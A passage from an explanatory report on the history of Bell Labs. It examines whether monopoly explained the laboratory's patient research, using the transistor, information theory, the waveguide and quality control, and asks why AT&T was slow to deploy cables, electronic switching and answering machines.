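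Shockley's first design failed. He calculated that an external electric field would change the number of electrons free to move in a semiconductor, and so control the current. In experiments in 1946 and 1947, the effect was at best about a thousandth of what he had predicted, and sometimes in the wrong direction. John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, suggested that the affected electrons were stuck at the surface and could not carry current.

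Bardeen and Walter Brattain then tested this idea with experiments. In late 1947 they placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that a current through one contact increased the current through the other. This amplifier worked on a different principle from Shockley's. Holes were moving through n-type germanium, where physicists had concentrated on the electrons and largely ignored the few holes. Once Shockley understood this, he designed a better device, the junction transistor, which Bell Labs built in reliable form in 1951.

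Kelly and the other research managers could have refused to form the group in 1945, or moved its members to other work when the first design failed, but they had little reason to. The group cost about $1 million in the two years before the discovery. Even without an amplifier, the research was likely to improve other devices in the network, such as rectifiers, which let current flow in only one direction. The failure also raised a good scientific question, and answering it led to the transistor.

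Turning the discovery into a product took longer and cost more. In 1948 managers set up a separate development group, which by 1950 had more people than the research group. Early transistors were so delicate that slamming a door could change how they performed. Hearing aids were the first products to use them in large numbers, followed by military equipment and the telephone network. Around 1960, vacuum tubes still outsold transistors by about two to one.

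The transistor is only partly an example of patient research. Bell Labs spent more than ten years building up the staff and knowledge for it, but the project itself produced a working device in about two years. Nelson thought that a small company could not have afforded such high-priced scientists with no guarantee of profit. But he also thought that a university might have invented the transistor, and that wartime research on germanium at Purdue University could have led to it.

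### Information theory

The mathematician Claude Shannon was working on a general theory of communication in 1939, two years before he joined Bell Labs. During the Second World War he worked mainly on secret codes and systems for aiming antiaircraft guns. He published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in Bell Labs' own journal in 1948, building on papers that the Bell engineers Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had written in the 1920s.

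Shannon measured information by how uncertain the receiver is before a message arrives. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in one message, in bits, is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss carries one bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time carries only about 0.47 bits, because the result is usually easy to guess. An efficient code could therefore record a long series of such tosses in about half as many binary digits as tosses.

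He also showed that every communication channel has a maximum rate, called its capacity. For a channel with random background noise, the formula is:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second. A suitable code can make errors as rare as the user wants at any rate below that, but not above it. Before Shannon, engineers generally assumed that reducing errors on a noisy line meant sending more slowly or using more power.

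Shannon's proof showed that good error-correcting codes exist but gave no practical way to build them. Other mathematicians and engineers took decades to find them. NASA was using error-correcting codes on spacecraft by about 1970, but modems did not come close to the capacity of ordinary telephone lines until the 1990s.

Shannon's supervisors could have told him to work on something else, but stopping his work on the theory would have saved little more than part of one salary, because it needed no team or laboratory equipment. Gertner points out that nobody forced Bell Labs to employ mathematicians like Shannon, and that telephone companies in other countries did not do this kind of work. He also quotes John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, who said that people could only speculate about why Kelly's generation invested so heavily in "the unknown".

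Information theory is good evidence that Bell Labs' managers tolerated work with no clear use, but weaker evidence that such work needs a monopoly's budget. A university could easily have paid for Shannon's research, and he later moved to MIT.

### The millimeter waveguide

The waveguide, a hollow metal pipe that carries radio waves, took far longer to develop than the transistor or information theory and never entered commercial service. Bell Labs hoped to bury such pipes between cities and send enormous numbers of calls through them on waves a few millimeters long.

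The research began in 1931 and 1932, when George Southworth identified the patterns in which waves travel through a pipe. In 1933 three Bell theorists found one pattern that loses very little energy. In a perfect pipe, its losses fall as the frequency rises, and higher frequencies can carry more calls. In practice, small bends and dents turn some of the energy into other patterns, which fade much faster.

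The Bell System Technical Journal's *WT4 Millimeter Waveguide System* (1977) gives the main decision points:

- 1959: Bell Labs begins to develop a system with a two-inch pipe and vacuum-tube amplifiers.
- 1962: It abandons the system. The tubes are expensive and unreliable, and the pipe would carry more calls than AT&T needs.
- 1968: Bell Labs, Western Electric and AT&T's Long Lines department restart the work, using new solid-state devices instead of tubes.
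- 1974–1976: They test 14 kilometers of waveguide in northern New Jersey.
- 1977: The system works, but the date of its first commercial use is uncertain.

A single pipe 60 millimeters wide could carry 238,000 two-way calls, and new electronics could later double that number. Amplifying stations could be 50 to 60 kilometers apart. The engineers kept the pipe straight by mounting it on spring-loaded rollers inside a steel casing.

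The difficulty with the waveguide was cost. Suppose a route costs $240 million to build and can carry 240,000 calls. Each circuit costs $1,000 if the route is full, but $10,000 if customers need only 24,000 circuits. The waveguide would have been cheap on a very busy route that filled up quickly, but growth in long-distance traffic slowed in the 1970s.

Meanwhile, a better technology, optical fiber, had appeared. In 1970 a team at Corning Glass made the first glass fiber clear enough to carry light over long distances, and Bell Labs developed a semiconductor laser that worked at room temperature, according to IEEE-USA InSight, an engineering magazine. AT&T tested optical fiber with customers in Chicago in 1977 and introduced its first commercial system in 1980.

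In mid-1963, Stewart Miller told about three dozen waveguide researchers at Bell Labs to finish their projects and switch to optical communication, according to *1970 Fiber optics* by the technology writer Trudy Bell (1988). They spent the rest of the 1960s mainly on sending laser beams through hollow pipes, according to Optica, the professional society for optics. Bell Labs expected these pipes to come into use after the millimeter waveguide, on a timetable of several decades. It dropped them in 1972, two years after Corning's discovery.

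Managers could stop the waveguide project, and did so in 1962. They restarted it because long-distance traffic had kept growing and the new devices had solved the problem with the tubes. Long Lines, the intended user, was a partner and could have objected. Continuing after 1970 was also reasonable for a time, since fiber was unproven and its lasers still wore out quickly.

The waveguide is probably the long Bell Labs project that best fits Gertner's description. Researchers worked on it for more than forty years and solved the technical problems. But a long timetable is risky if an outside company can produce something better in the meantime. The early research still contributed to radar, microwave radio and satellite communication.

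### Statistical quality control

Walter Shewhart's work relates most directly to making a technology dependable. He was a physicist in Western Electric's inspection department. In May 1924 he sent his supervisor a short memo with a sketch of a control chart, a graph that helps a factory tell ordinary variation from a real fault. His department became part of Bell Labs the following year.

No factory makes perfectly identical products. If a manager adjusts a machine after every small change in the number of defects, the adjustments themselves can make the product less consistent. If he ignores every change, he will miss the day when a tool breaks or a supplier sends poor material. Shewhart's solution was to calculate how much variation chance alone would normally produce, and to investigate only results outside that range. For the share of defective items in a sample, the limits are:

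average share ± 3 × √(average share × (1 − average share) ÷ sample size)

Suppose an inspector checks samples of 400 relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges, and 4% are usually defective. The limits are about 1% and 7%, so a sample with 5% defective is no reason to adjust the machine, but one with 8% is a good reason to look for a specific cause.

In 1931 Shewhart set out the full theory in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. His colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out how many items to inspect in each batch and how many defects to allow before rejecting it. During the Second World War the US military used sampling methods that Bell Labs' statisticians had helped design. Japanese manufacturers took up statistical quality control in the 1950s.

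Shewhart's managers could have ended this work at any time, and Western Electric's factories could have ignored it. But the work needed only a small staff and addressed a problem the company already had. The Bell System also had an unusually strong reason to care about defects, because it owned the telephones in customers' homes and paid for the repairs.

Shewhart's work supports the idea that the Bell System invested in foundations that made its technology more reliable. It does not show that reliability required delay, because he improved the production of equipment that the company was already installing. His method also did not depend on monopoly, since the Japanese manufacturers who adopted it had many competitors.

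### Are the famous projects typical?

Only the waveguide took decades to reach a full working system. The transistor and information theory produced their central results much faster, though both depended on earlier research and needed years of further development. The four projects support a more modest version of Gertner's thesis, which is that Bell Labs kept good scientists for long periods, let them change direction, and did not demand a product from every project.

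Pierce also linked this patience to AT&T's business. He thought that steady income from telephone service suited research much better than manufacturing, where markets and revenue fluctuate. As an insider, he was well informed but also sympathetic to the company, and he published the memoir a year after the government filed its second antitrust suit. Gertner himself ends with a different emphasis, suggesting that the most important factor may have been that researchers worked for a company that could manufacture their inventions and use them in its own network.

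The best-known projects are also a biased sample, because people remember successes like the transistor and have mostly forgotten the long projects that failed. Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025) quotes Gertner's earlier book as saying that the odds in technology "have always tilted toward failure", and that this was one reason Kelly gave researchers so much freedom. OTA says that some of the research never paid off, and the National Research Council notes that the Bell System never adopted some of Bell Labs' inventions. The waveguide's failure is unusually well documented because Bell Labs' journal devoted an entire issue to the project.

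The same problem can hide the opposite mistake of ending promising research too early. Bell Labs had moved Jansky to other work before his discovery became the starting point for radio astronomy. A list of Bell Labs' achievements would not show whether managers ended other promising research too early.

A fair test would follow every research project that Bell Labs authorized in a given year, successful or not, until it ended. Lloyd Humphrey's review of project documents in California did not do this, because it was meant to decide who should pay for the work.

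## Was it the monopoly that made Bell Labs patient?

Monopoly probably helped, but it was not enough to produce a laboratory like Bell Labs. Several companies that had competitors also did long-term research. AT&T had other advantages, including its size, a national network full of difficult problems and, after 1945, a large supply of well-trained physicists.

Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* gives the usual explanation, that Bell Labs could afford to give its best scientists freedom because AT&T had a regulated monopoly. Gertner takes a similar view. Economists have debated whether monopoly encourages research since the 1940s, with arguments on both sides.

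### What economic theory predicts

Richard Nelson made a well-known argument for large, diversified firms in 1959 and repeated it in his study of the transistor. He argued that the results of basic research are hard to predict, so a company with few products cannot be confident of using them, but a company with a wide range of products and technologies has a better chance. Suppose a discovery is equally likely to be useful in any one of 50 lines of business. A firm in one of them has a 2% chance of being able to use it, while a firm in 20 has a 40% chance, and the research costs both firms the same.

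This argument fits the Bell System well, but it depends on breadth, so a broad company with strong competitors would have the same advantage. Monopoly adds something only if it makes a firm more confident that it will still be in business when the results arrive. Nelson (2006) also recalls, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, that the 1959 paper generally favored universities and public laboratories for basic research, because they were more likely than corporate laboratories to publish everything they found.

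Joseph Schumpeter made a broader case for large firms in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that big companies had become the main source of technical progress, and that some protection from competitors, such as a patent, could make a risky investment worthwhile. But Schumpeter thought even a firm with no direct competitors had to keep improving, because someone might invent a replacement for its product. His argument therefore supports the idea that AT&T's size helped Bell Labs, but not the idea that a lack of threats did.

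The economist Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a reason to expect less from a monopolist. It already earns a profit from the old technology, so an invention is worth only the difference:

value of an invention to a monopolist = profit after the invention − profit before it

Suppose customers buy 10 million units of a product each year at $10, and 1 million fewer for every dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $10 to make, and an invention would cut that to $6. A monopolist charges $15 before the invention and $13 after it. Its profit rises from $25 million to $49 million, so the invention is worth $24 million a year. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is $10, and an inventor can charge the manufacturers a royalty of up to $4 on each of the 10 million units, earning up to $40 million a year.

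Arrow assumed that the invention lowered the cost of an existing product and that only the monopolist could invent. The result can be different for new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that would sell both the old and new products with a newcomer that would have to compete against the old one. The monopolist has more to gain than the newcomer if the new product is better than the old one.

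Arrow's monopolist also sets its own prices, whereas regulators limited AT&T's profit before and after an invention. His formula therefore does not apply directly to the Bell System, especially since customers paid for most of the research.

Some of Arrow's other points favor Bell Labs. He thought private firms would generally invest too little in research, especially basic research, because it is risky and other people can use the results without paying. A monopolist may keep more of the benefit. A large corporation can also insure itself against failures by running many projects, each small compared with its revenue. Research at Bell Labs cost so little compared with the Bell System's revenue that AT&T could easily survive the failure of any one project.

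The same protection also weakens the incentive to work efficiently. Arrow compares insurance with military cost-plus contracts, in which the government pays a supplier's expenses plus a fee. The supplier can take on work that would be too risky at a fixed price, but it has less reason to keep those expenses down. AT&T's arrangement with its customers was similar, so it probably encouraged both patience and some waste.

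AT&T's record does not fit well with economists' common expectation that monopolies are slow to explore new technology. The historian Galambos (1992), in *Theodore N. Vail and the role of innovation in the modern Bell*, cites a study of productivity, meaning output relative to the labor, capital and other resources used. The Bell System's productivity rose by 3.8% a year from 1947 to 1979, against 1.8% in the private economy as a whole. Productivity growth is an imperfect measure of innovation, because a telephone network also gets cheaper to run per call as traffic grows. The Bell System's lead was also wider than average between 1972 and 1979, when competitors were already entering its markets.

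### An early monopoly without research

The Bell companies did very little long-term research in the 1880s, even though Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept out nearly all competitors, which suggests that monopoly alone was not enough to produce it. Hoddeson, in *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs*, describes a small technical staff that mostly worked by trial and error. Hammond Hayes, the first person in the company with a doctorate, became head of that staff in 1885. He hired a handful of university-trained scientists over the next twenty years, but they worked mainly as engineers. The historian Reich (1980), in *Industrial Research and the Pursuit of Corporate Security*, argues that the way managers thought about business and technology held back progress until AT&T's reorganization in 1907.

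The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the relevant physics was new. Heinrich Hertz confirmed the existence of electromagnetic waves only in 1888, and few American companies had research laboratories before 1900.

Competition did not produce a research program either. After the patents expired, the Bell companies grew from about 300,000 telephones in 1895 to nearly 2.3 million in 1905. Galambos writes that price competition and rapid expansion overshadowed technical work in these years. By 1907 AT&T could not sell its bonds, and a group of bankers led by J. P. Morgan took control and put Theodore Vail in charge. A company in that position could hardly have paid for twenty years of physics research, which is some evidence for the monopoly explanation.

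### Research as a defense against rivals and radio

AT&T began organized research in 1911, when independent telephone companies were still strong. Vail's plan for beating them depended on long-distance service. According to Galambos, he believed that AT&T could control the industry only by connecting local exchanges better than any competitor could. He also told the president of Western Electric that its equipment had to equal what the independent manufacturers offered, and that some of it was reportedly "in every way inferior".

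Vail wanted a line from New York to San Francisco, but telephone signals faded too much over that distance. Loading coils, which reduce signal loss in a wire, had extended the network 2,100 miles from New York to Denver. Going farther required an amplifier. The company had a mechanical one, but it distorted speech, and on lines with loading coils it nearly destroyed the signal.

In 1910 Frank Jewett, later the first president of Bell Labs, asked the physicist Robert Millikan to recommend students who understood the new physics of electrons. Millikan suggested Harold Arnold, who arrived in January 1911. Three months later the company set up its first research branch. In 1912 the inventor Lee De Forest demonstrated a tube that could amplify weak signals but filled with blue haze when the current was too strong. Arnold solved the problem by removing almost all the gas from the tube. The transcontinental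 line opened in January 1915, only four years after Arnold was hired.

Radio gave AT&T another reason to do this work. Reich argues that the company wanted to lead in radio because radio threatened the dominance of telephone wires. An amplifying tube could strengthen a signal in a wire or, in a different circuit, generate the continuous radio waves that carry speech, so patents on the tube were valuable in both businesses. AT&T also tried to patent as many alternative methods as it could. One engineer, Raymond Heising, applied for three patents on radio circuits within a year and acknowledged that one was a minor change to a colleague's design.

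Rivalry even contributed to one of Bell Labs' most important discoveries in pure physics. Arnold had a patent dispute with Irving Langmuir of General Electric (GE) over the high-vacuum tube and wanted to understand the science behind it. Hoddeson traces Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer's electron experiments partly to that dispute. The experiments showed that electrons behave like waves, a central idea of quantum mechanics, though Davisson and Germer did not at first realize that their work was related to the theory.

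AT&T started its research program while it was fighting for its position, which is a serious problem for the claim that freedom from rivals led it to invest in foundational research. It is less of a problem for the claim that monopoly *sustained* the program. By 1926, when AT&T left radio broadcasting, it had defeated most of its telephone competitors, yet its research continued to grow. By 1930 the vacuum-tube department alone had almost 200 scientists and other staff.

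Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* notes that by 1930 Bell Labs had a near-monopoly's money and great strength in a few fields, but did not stand out among the best industrial laboratories. Something other than AT&T's secure income must have changed between 1930 and the invention of the transistor in 1947.

### New physics, the war and the supply of scientists

One change was that European physicists developed a quantum theory of solids between 1926 and 1933, which explained much better how metals and semiconductors behave. Bell Labs was well placed to learn it. Physicist Karl Darrow toured European and American laboratories and invited visitors to speak, including Erwin Schrödinger in 1927. Walter Brattain attended a summer course on the theory of metals in 1931 and repeated the material for his colleagues.

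The Depression gave some Bell Labs scientists time to study quantum physics, because in 1932 the Labs cut its working week from five and a half days to four. The cut shows that AT&T's monopoly did not fully protect research from a fall in business.

After Kelly became director of research, he set up a small group that included Shockley and Foster Nix, who recalled being told that they could work on whatever they pleased. Nix, Shockley and several colleagues met every week for more than four years to study new books on solids. In 1940 Bell Labs' metallurgists, who were working on silicon radio detectors, accidentally made the first silicon p–n junction, a boundary between p-type and n-type silicon. When light fell on it, it produced a voltage about a hundred times larger than the physicists had seen from other materials. Kelly saw that the junction might lead to an amplifier without vacuum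 tubes.

The Second World War interrupted some of this research but made the later work easier. Military projects required much purer silicon and germanium, and by 1945 scientists had good methods for producing both. The war also persuaded governments and companies that physics was worth paying for. Bell Labs hired the theorists John Bardeen in 1945 and Conyers Herring in 1946, and set up three new groups for basic research.

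Bell Labs attracted scientists mainly by letting them choose problems, publish and keep close ties with universities, and many who worked there would not have accepted a job at any other company. Nelson found that its salaries were not especially high for an industrial laboratory. AT&T's steady income made its promises of such freedom more believable, but a company with competitors could make them too.

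The supply of scientists explains the timing of Bell Labs' best years better than it explains why Bell Labs was ahead of other companies' laboratories. Every large company could recruit from the same universities and read the same wartime research. Even Kelly's hiring during the Depression was not unusual. *Whatever happened to the industrial R&D lab?*, published in Works in Progress, reports that large industrial laboratories generally added staff and increased research spending throughout that period.

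### Military contracts

The federal government was a major customer of Bell Labs. Most of the Labs' engineers did military work during the Second World War, and large contracts for missiles and radar continued through the Cold War. This income did not depend on telephone rates, and it could have made AT&T more willing to support research with no early payoff.

But the government mostly paid for development. The encyclopedia article *Research and Development* lists the four American industries that received the most federal research money in 1960, including electrical and communications equipment. All four spent at least 80% of their research and development funds on development. That figure is for the whole industry, but Nelson's count of Bell Labs' professional staff at about the same time gives a similar share.

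Military money also brought pressures. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, described them in a comment published with Arrow's paper. Companies competing for aircraft and missile contracts tended to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to choose the most optimistic proposal. The resulting specifications could be so unrealistic that they caused long delays. Such contracts do little to explain Bell Labs' patience in basic research, which AT&T paid for mainly through the license contract.

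The military contribution to long-term research at Bell Labs was probably more indirect. It gave scientists better materials and instruments, and the armed forces later bought early transistors at prices few other customers would pay.

### Fear of antitrust action

AT&T had political reasons to support science. The government brought antitrust cases against the company and, in the 1930s, investigated it at length. The transistor gave AT&T a good answer to people who wanted to break it up. Published discoveries and widely available patents also made its monopoly look more like a public service.

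Vail understood the value of this early. Galambos describes Vail's speeches about technical progress as partly a public relations campaign, although Vail told his own employees the same thing. In August 1949, a few months after the government filed its suit, Bell Labs president Oliver Buckley argued in a letter to The New York Times that a research director should give scientists freedom and protect them from immediate business demands. Thirty years later, Morris Tanenbaum argued that California should keep the license contract because research would be lost without it.

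These examples show that AT&T used research to defend itself, but not that it paid for the research for that purpose. The dates do not fit that explanation especially well. The research branch predates the Kingsbury Commitment by more than two years, and Bell Labs' managers formed the transistor group before the 1949 suit. Buckley and Kelly had been discussing basic research since the late 1930s.

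Political pressure explains AT&T's openness better than its patience. A company that only wanted to impress regulators could have chosen popular projects with quick results. The openness also had another cause, since Bell Labs needed to let scientists publish in order to hire them.

### A network full of problems

The telephone network gave researchers difficult problems and a reliable use for the solutions. A small improvement in an amplifier could save money in thousands of places, and a design that worked in one city had to work with equipment of different ages everywhere else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* describes such a "problem-rich" environment as a main strength of the great corporate laboratories, because practical difficulties often led to basic discoveries.

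Hoddeson's history supports this. Bell brought in electron physicists because it needed a long-distance amplifier, and their work on vacuum tubes led to basic studies of electrons in metals. The limits of the tubes then led Kelly toward semiconductors. In 1959 Nelson still partly accepted the conventional idea that scientists did basic research with little awareness of practical uses. He later wrote that studying the transistor changed his mind.

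The network is hard to separate from the monopoly, since Vail built the network largely by pursuing a monopoly. If a dozen companies had owned the American telephone system, each would have gained less from a better amplifier and would have had to agree with the others on how to use it. But the benefits of the network's size and unity had little to do with a lack of rivals. A large manufacturer such as GE also had many factories, products and unsolved problems.

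### Laboratories in companies with rivals

Other American companies did long-term research during the same period, and all of them had at least some competitors:

| Company | Market position | Example of long-term research |
|---|---|---|
| GE | Dominated electric lamps, but competed with Westinghouse in electrical machinery | Irving Langmuir's work on the chemistry of surfaces, which won the 1932 Nobel Prize |
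| DuPont | The leading American chemical company, with several large competitors | Basic research on polymers from 1928, which led to nylon |
| IBM | Led the computer industry, with smaller rivals | The scanning tunneling microscope of 1981, which can show individual atoms |
| Xerox | Patents protected its copiers until the mid-1970s | Personal computing, office networks and laser printing in the 1970s |

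Bell Labs was part of a wider movement toward industrial research. Harvard Growth Lab's *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026) describes an analysis of 1.6 million American patents that found a rapid shift toward scientific, team-based invention. The Complexity Science Hub, which took part in the study, dates the shift to the early 1920s, when the industrial laboratory spread from the German-speaking world through the United States. The directors of about twenty laboratories, including those of GE, General Motors, Eastman Kodak and Bell, met for lunch every month to discuss staff, patents and organization, and sometimes visited one another's laboratories.

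*Three Common Misconceptions About the Nature and Nurture of Research* likewise points out that GE, IBM, DuPont and Xerox shared many of Bell Labs' key characteristics. In *Back to the future of industrial research*, Lenfle and Le Masson (2025) examine how some of these laboratories worked between 1902 and 1948. They argue that research at GE, AT&T and DuPont succeeded because research, company strategy, product development and the scientific community were closely connected, with each influencing the others. On this view, managers tied research carefully to the company's plans rather than simply leaving scientists alone and hoping for useful results, and work on new products led to scientific discoveries as well as the reverse.

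Their explanation fits Bell Labs' early history and does not require a monopoly. But they chose only successful laboratories. To show that these connections caused the success, they would also need to examine laboratories that had similar connections but failed.

The comparison is also weak because none of these companies faced competition in which many similar firms sell the same product and earn almost no profit. IBM and Xerox were so dominant in their main markets that the government brought antitrust cases against them too. The evidence shows that a company can have rivals and still support long-term research, but those that did so on a large scale were usually rich and well protected.

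Companies with competitors could also sustain basic research for decades. *What DuPont's deep R&D cuts mean for science* (2016) reports that corporate research flourished from the 1950s through the 1980s, and that DuPont's central laboratory published heavily during that period. DuPont made its deepest cuts to basic research only around 2016, when it was merging with Dow, another chemical company, and under pressure to meet business demands. Business pressure eventually did much to end the company's basic research.

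### Other telephone monopolies

Monopoly alone was not enough to produce a laboratory like Bell's. Thousands of independent telephone companies in the United States were the only suppliers in their towns, and many had regulated rates much like those of the Bell companies, but almost none did basic research. Nelson's argument would predict this, because the companies were too small to use most of the results.

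Foreign monopolies are a better comparison because many were national. The British Post Office took over nearly all of Britain's telephones in 1912. Its research station at Dollis Hill, in London, did excellent engineering. Tommy Flowers and his colleagues there built Colossus, an electronic computer for breaking German codes, during the Second World War. In France, the state telecommunications laboratory designed one of the first digital telephone exchanges, which opened in Brittany in 1970. The large laboratories of Japan's telephone monopoly made important contributions to optical fiber.

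These laboratories were comparable to Bell Labs in some areas of engineering, but none matched its record in physics and mathematics. The most important British advance in optical communication came from outside the Post Office monopoly. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham explained how glass fibers could carry telephone calls over long distances. They worked for a British laboratory owned by ITT, an American company that competed to sell equipment to the Post Office.

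Size accounts for part of the difference. In the mid-1950s the United States had more than half of the world's telephones, and the Bell System had most of those. Control over money probably mattered too. The British Post Office was a government department until 1969, so its spending competed with other public needs, while AT&T's managers set their own research budget.

### What the monopoly contributed

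A monopoly was not enough to produce long-term research, since earlier, smaller and foreign telephone monopolies did much less of it than the Bell System. Nor was a monopoly strictly necessary, since GE and DuPont did long-term research without one. It is harder to say whether a company without a monopoly could have matched the scale of Bell Labs, because there was no competitive firm of similar size, with a similar network, to compare it with.

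The monopoly probably made the research program easier to keep. AT&T started the program to solve a practical problem and protect itself from rivals. Once the rivals had gone, its managers could use customers' money to keep paying for physics through long periods without a major product. But they still had to want the research, as Vail, Jewett and Kelly did. The managers who held the first telephone monopoly in the 1880s mostly did not.

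## Did the Bell System deploy new technology slowly, and was the delay careful?

The Bell System was slow to introduce several important technologies, but caution about harm was the main reason in only a few cases. Its engineers sometimes waited until they could trust new equipment. In other cases AT&T was protecting its business, its operating companies had good reasons to keep old exchanges running, or the FCC had not made radio frequencies available.

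A long gap between invention and use shows at most that AT&T was free to wait, not that it used the time to make the technology reliable.

| Technology | Early milestone | In use | Main reasons for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in Atlantic telephone cables | 1947: invention of the transistor | 1970 | Reliability |
| Electronic switching | 1945: start of research | 1965 | Reliability, cost and immature components |
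| Answering machine | 1934: trial of a working model | Early 1950s | Fear of losing telephone calls |
| Customers' own equipment | 1948: complaint to the FCC | 1968–1977 | Control of the equipment market, with some real technical risk |
| Dial service | 1889: invention of the automatic switch | 1919–1978 | Organization and cost |
| Cellular telephony | 1947: Bell Labs proposal | 1983 | Immature technology and FCC decisions |

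Bell Labs' working answering machine of 1934 is a more meaningful early milestone than its 1947 proposal for cellular telephony, which the electronics of the time could not support.

There is good evidence that AT&T could delay new technology. The National Research Council found that monopoly left the Bell System under little pressure to introduce new services quickly. Bolter and colleagues give the example of telephones in colors other than black, which independent telephone companies began offering in 1926 and the Bell System in 1955. Safety testing a new color would not have taken 29 years.

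### Waiting for reliable equipment

The first transatlantic telephone cable is the clearest case of caution. AT&T, the British Post Office and a Canadian company opened it on 25 September 1956. The section between Scotland and Newfoundland had two cables, one for each direction, each with 51 built-in amplifiers. The transistor was almost nine years old by then, but these amplifiers used vacuum tubes that Bell Labs had designed in the late 1930s.

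The engineers chose an old tube design because repairs would be expensive. Many of the amplifiers lay more than two miles below the surface. According to *Electron Tubes for the Transatlantic Cable System* (1957), lifting the cable to replace one could cost several hundred thousand dollars and interrupt service for a long time. A tube needed to last a few thousand hours in a home radio, a few years in a telephone building on land, and about twenty years in the cable.

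The number of tubes made this harder. The two cables contained about 300, and a single failure could put a cable out of service. If each tube has a 1% chance of failing within 20 years, the chance that all 300 survive is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If each tube has a 0.1% chance of failing, the figure rises to 74%. A tube that looks very reliable by itself may therefore be far too unreliable for an ocean cable.

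Mervin Kelly and the British Post Office's Sir Gordon Radley jointly recommended the design. In *Transatlantic Communications* (1957), they admitted that the tubes were inefficient by the standards of the day, but said the design was chosen for its proven reliability. The Bell System had tested it on a pair of cables between Florida and Cuba, which had worked since 1950 without an amplifier failure. Transistors used less power and would eventually allow cables to carry more calls, but nobody had yet shown that they would last long enough.

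The British had newer tubes with about six times the amplifying power, but had not tested their deep-water design as thoroughly. The partners used the British equipment in the shallower water between Newfoundland and Nova Scotia, where one cable could carry 60 two-way calls, compared with about 36 for the pair of Atlantic cables. Choosing reliability therefore left customers with fewer circuits. According to Hackaday's *What Lies Beneath the First Transatlantic Communications Cables* (2016), none of the tubes failed in the cable's 22 years of service.

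This caution delayed the use of transistors, which first appeared in an Atlantic telephone cable in 1970, but it did not delay the cable's opening. The planners concluded that only the older American design was ready for early service, and they finished nearly ten weeks ahead of schedule. Their caution had little to do with a lack of rivals. AT&T and its partners would have had to pay for every repair, as would a cable company with competitors.

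The development of electronic switching left a better record of what engineers did during a delay. Switching means connecting one customer's line to another's, which many telephone exchanges did automatically with electromechanical relays by the 1940s. Bell Labs wanted to use a computer whose stored program could be changed without rewiring the exchange. It developed the No. 1 Electronic Switching System (No. 1 ESS) to do this.

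The Bell Laboratories Record (1965) gives the main dates. Research began just after the Second World War, and a development group followed in 1953. Bell Labs ran a trial exchange in Morris, Illinois, in 1960 and opened the first commercial one in Succasunna, New Jersey, on 30 May 1965. The project was the largest development project Bell Labs had undertaken for the Bell System, and it took millions of working hours (one million hours is about 500 years of full-time work for one person).

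The Morris trial exchange served 435 lines, and its faults led Bell Labs to change every major idea in the design except the stored program. The exchange had two control units so that one could take over if the other failed, but the relays that switched between them took tens of milliseconds. If a customer was dialing at that moment, the exchange occasionally lost part of the number. The engineers replaced the relays with electronic gates that worked in microseconds. The gas-filled tubes that connected calls could not carry the current needed to ring an ordinary telephone. For Succasunna, Bell Labs replaced them with metal contacts sealed in glass, which were slower but worked better. It also replaced the tubes in the computer's memory with more reliable magnetic devices.

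Reliability was a serious concern because one computer controlled the whole exchange. *No. 1 ESS* (Keister, Ketchledge and Vaughan, 1964) explains that in an older exchange with several control units, the failure of one unit only reduced the number of calls the exchange could handle. In the new exchange, a failure could cut off every customer, so the designers duplicated all the essential equipment.

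A second control unit makes a complete outage much rarer. Suppose each of two units fails once every 2,000 hours on average, and a repair takes 4 hours. One or the other then fails about every 1,000 hours. The chance that the other unit also fails during the repair is 4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2%, so both are out of service together about once every 500,000 hours, or 57 years. The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated, but an error in the program could affect both units at once.

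*Organization of No. 1 ESS Stored Program* (1964) set a goal of only minutes of central processor downtime in 40 years. For a later version that handled data messages, *No. 1 ESS ADF* gives a limit of two hours of downtime in 40 years for the whole system, or three minutes a year. More than half of the stored program was for automatic maintenance, such as finding faults and reporting where they were.

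This is good evidence that AT&T sometimes used a delay to make a technology reliable. But testing took up only part of the twenty years from 1945 to 1965. The transistor did not exist when the research began, and vacuum tubes were too expensive and unreliable for a large exchange. Keister and colleagues also wrote that the new system had to compete with existing exchanges on cost. The delay was most clearly connected to correcting faults in the five years between Morris and Succasunna, though some of the changes made then were meant to save money or serve more lines.

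### Protecting the telephone business

AT&T held back the answering machine even though it already worked. In early 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a machine about six feet tall that answered the telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. For six months that year, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

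AT&T soon ordered Bell Labs to stop its research on magnetic recording. The historian Mark Clark later found Hickman's notebook and the related company memos in the Bell archives, and published his study, *Suppressing Innovation*, in 1993. The legal scholar Tim Wu made the story better known. Wu writes in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* that executives feared businessmen would avoid the telephone if someone could use a recording to challenge a written contract, and that people would stop discussing obscene or ethically doubtful matters on it. One executive wrote in 1930 that the possibility of a recorder on the line "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone".

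The American Telegraphone Company claimed that AT&T feared losing as much as a third of its business. The company was a rival that had failed to sell an earlier recording machine, so its claim is weak evidence of what AT&T believed.

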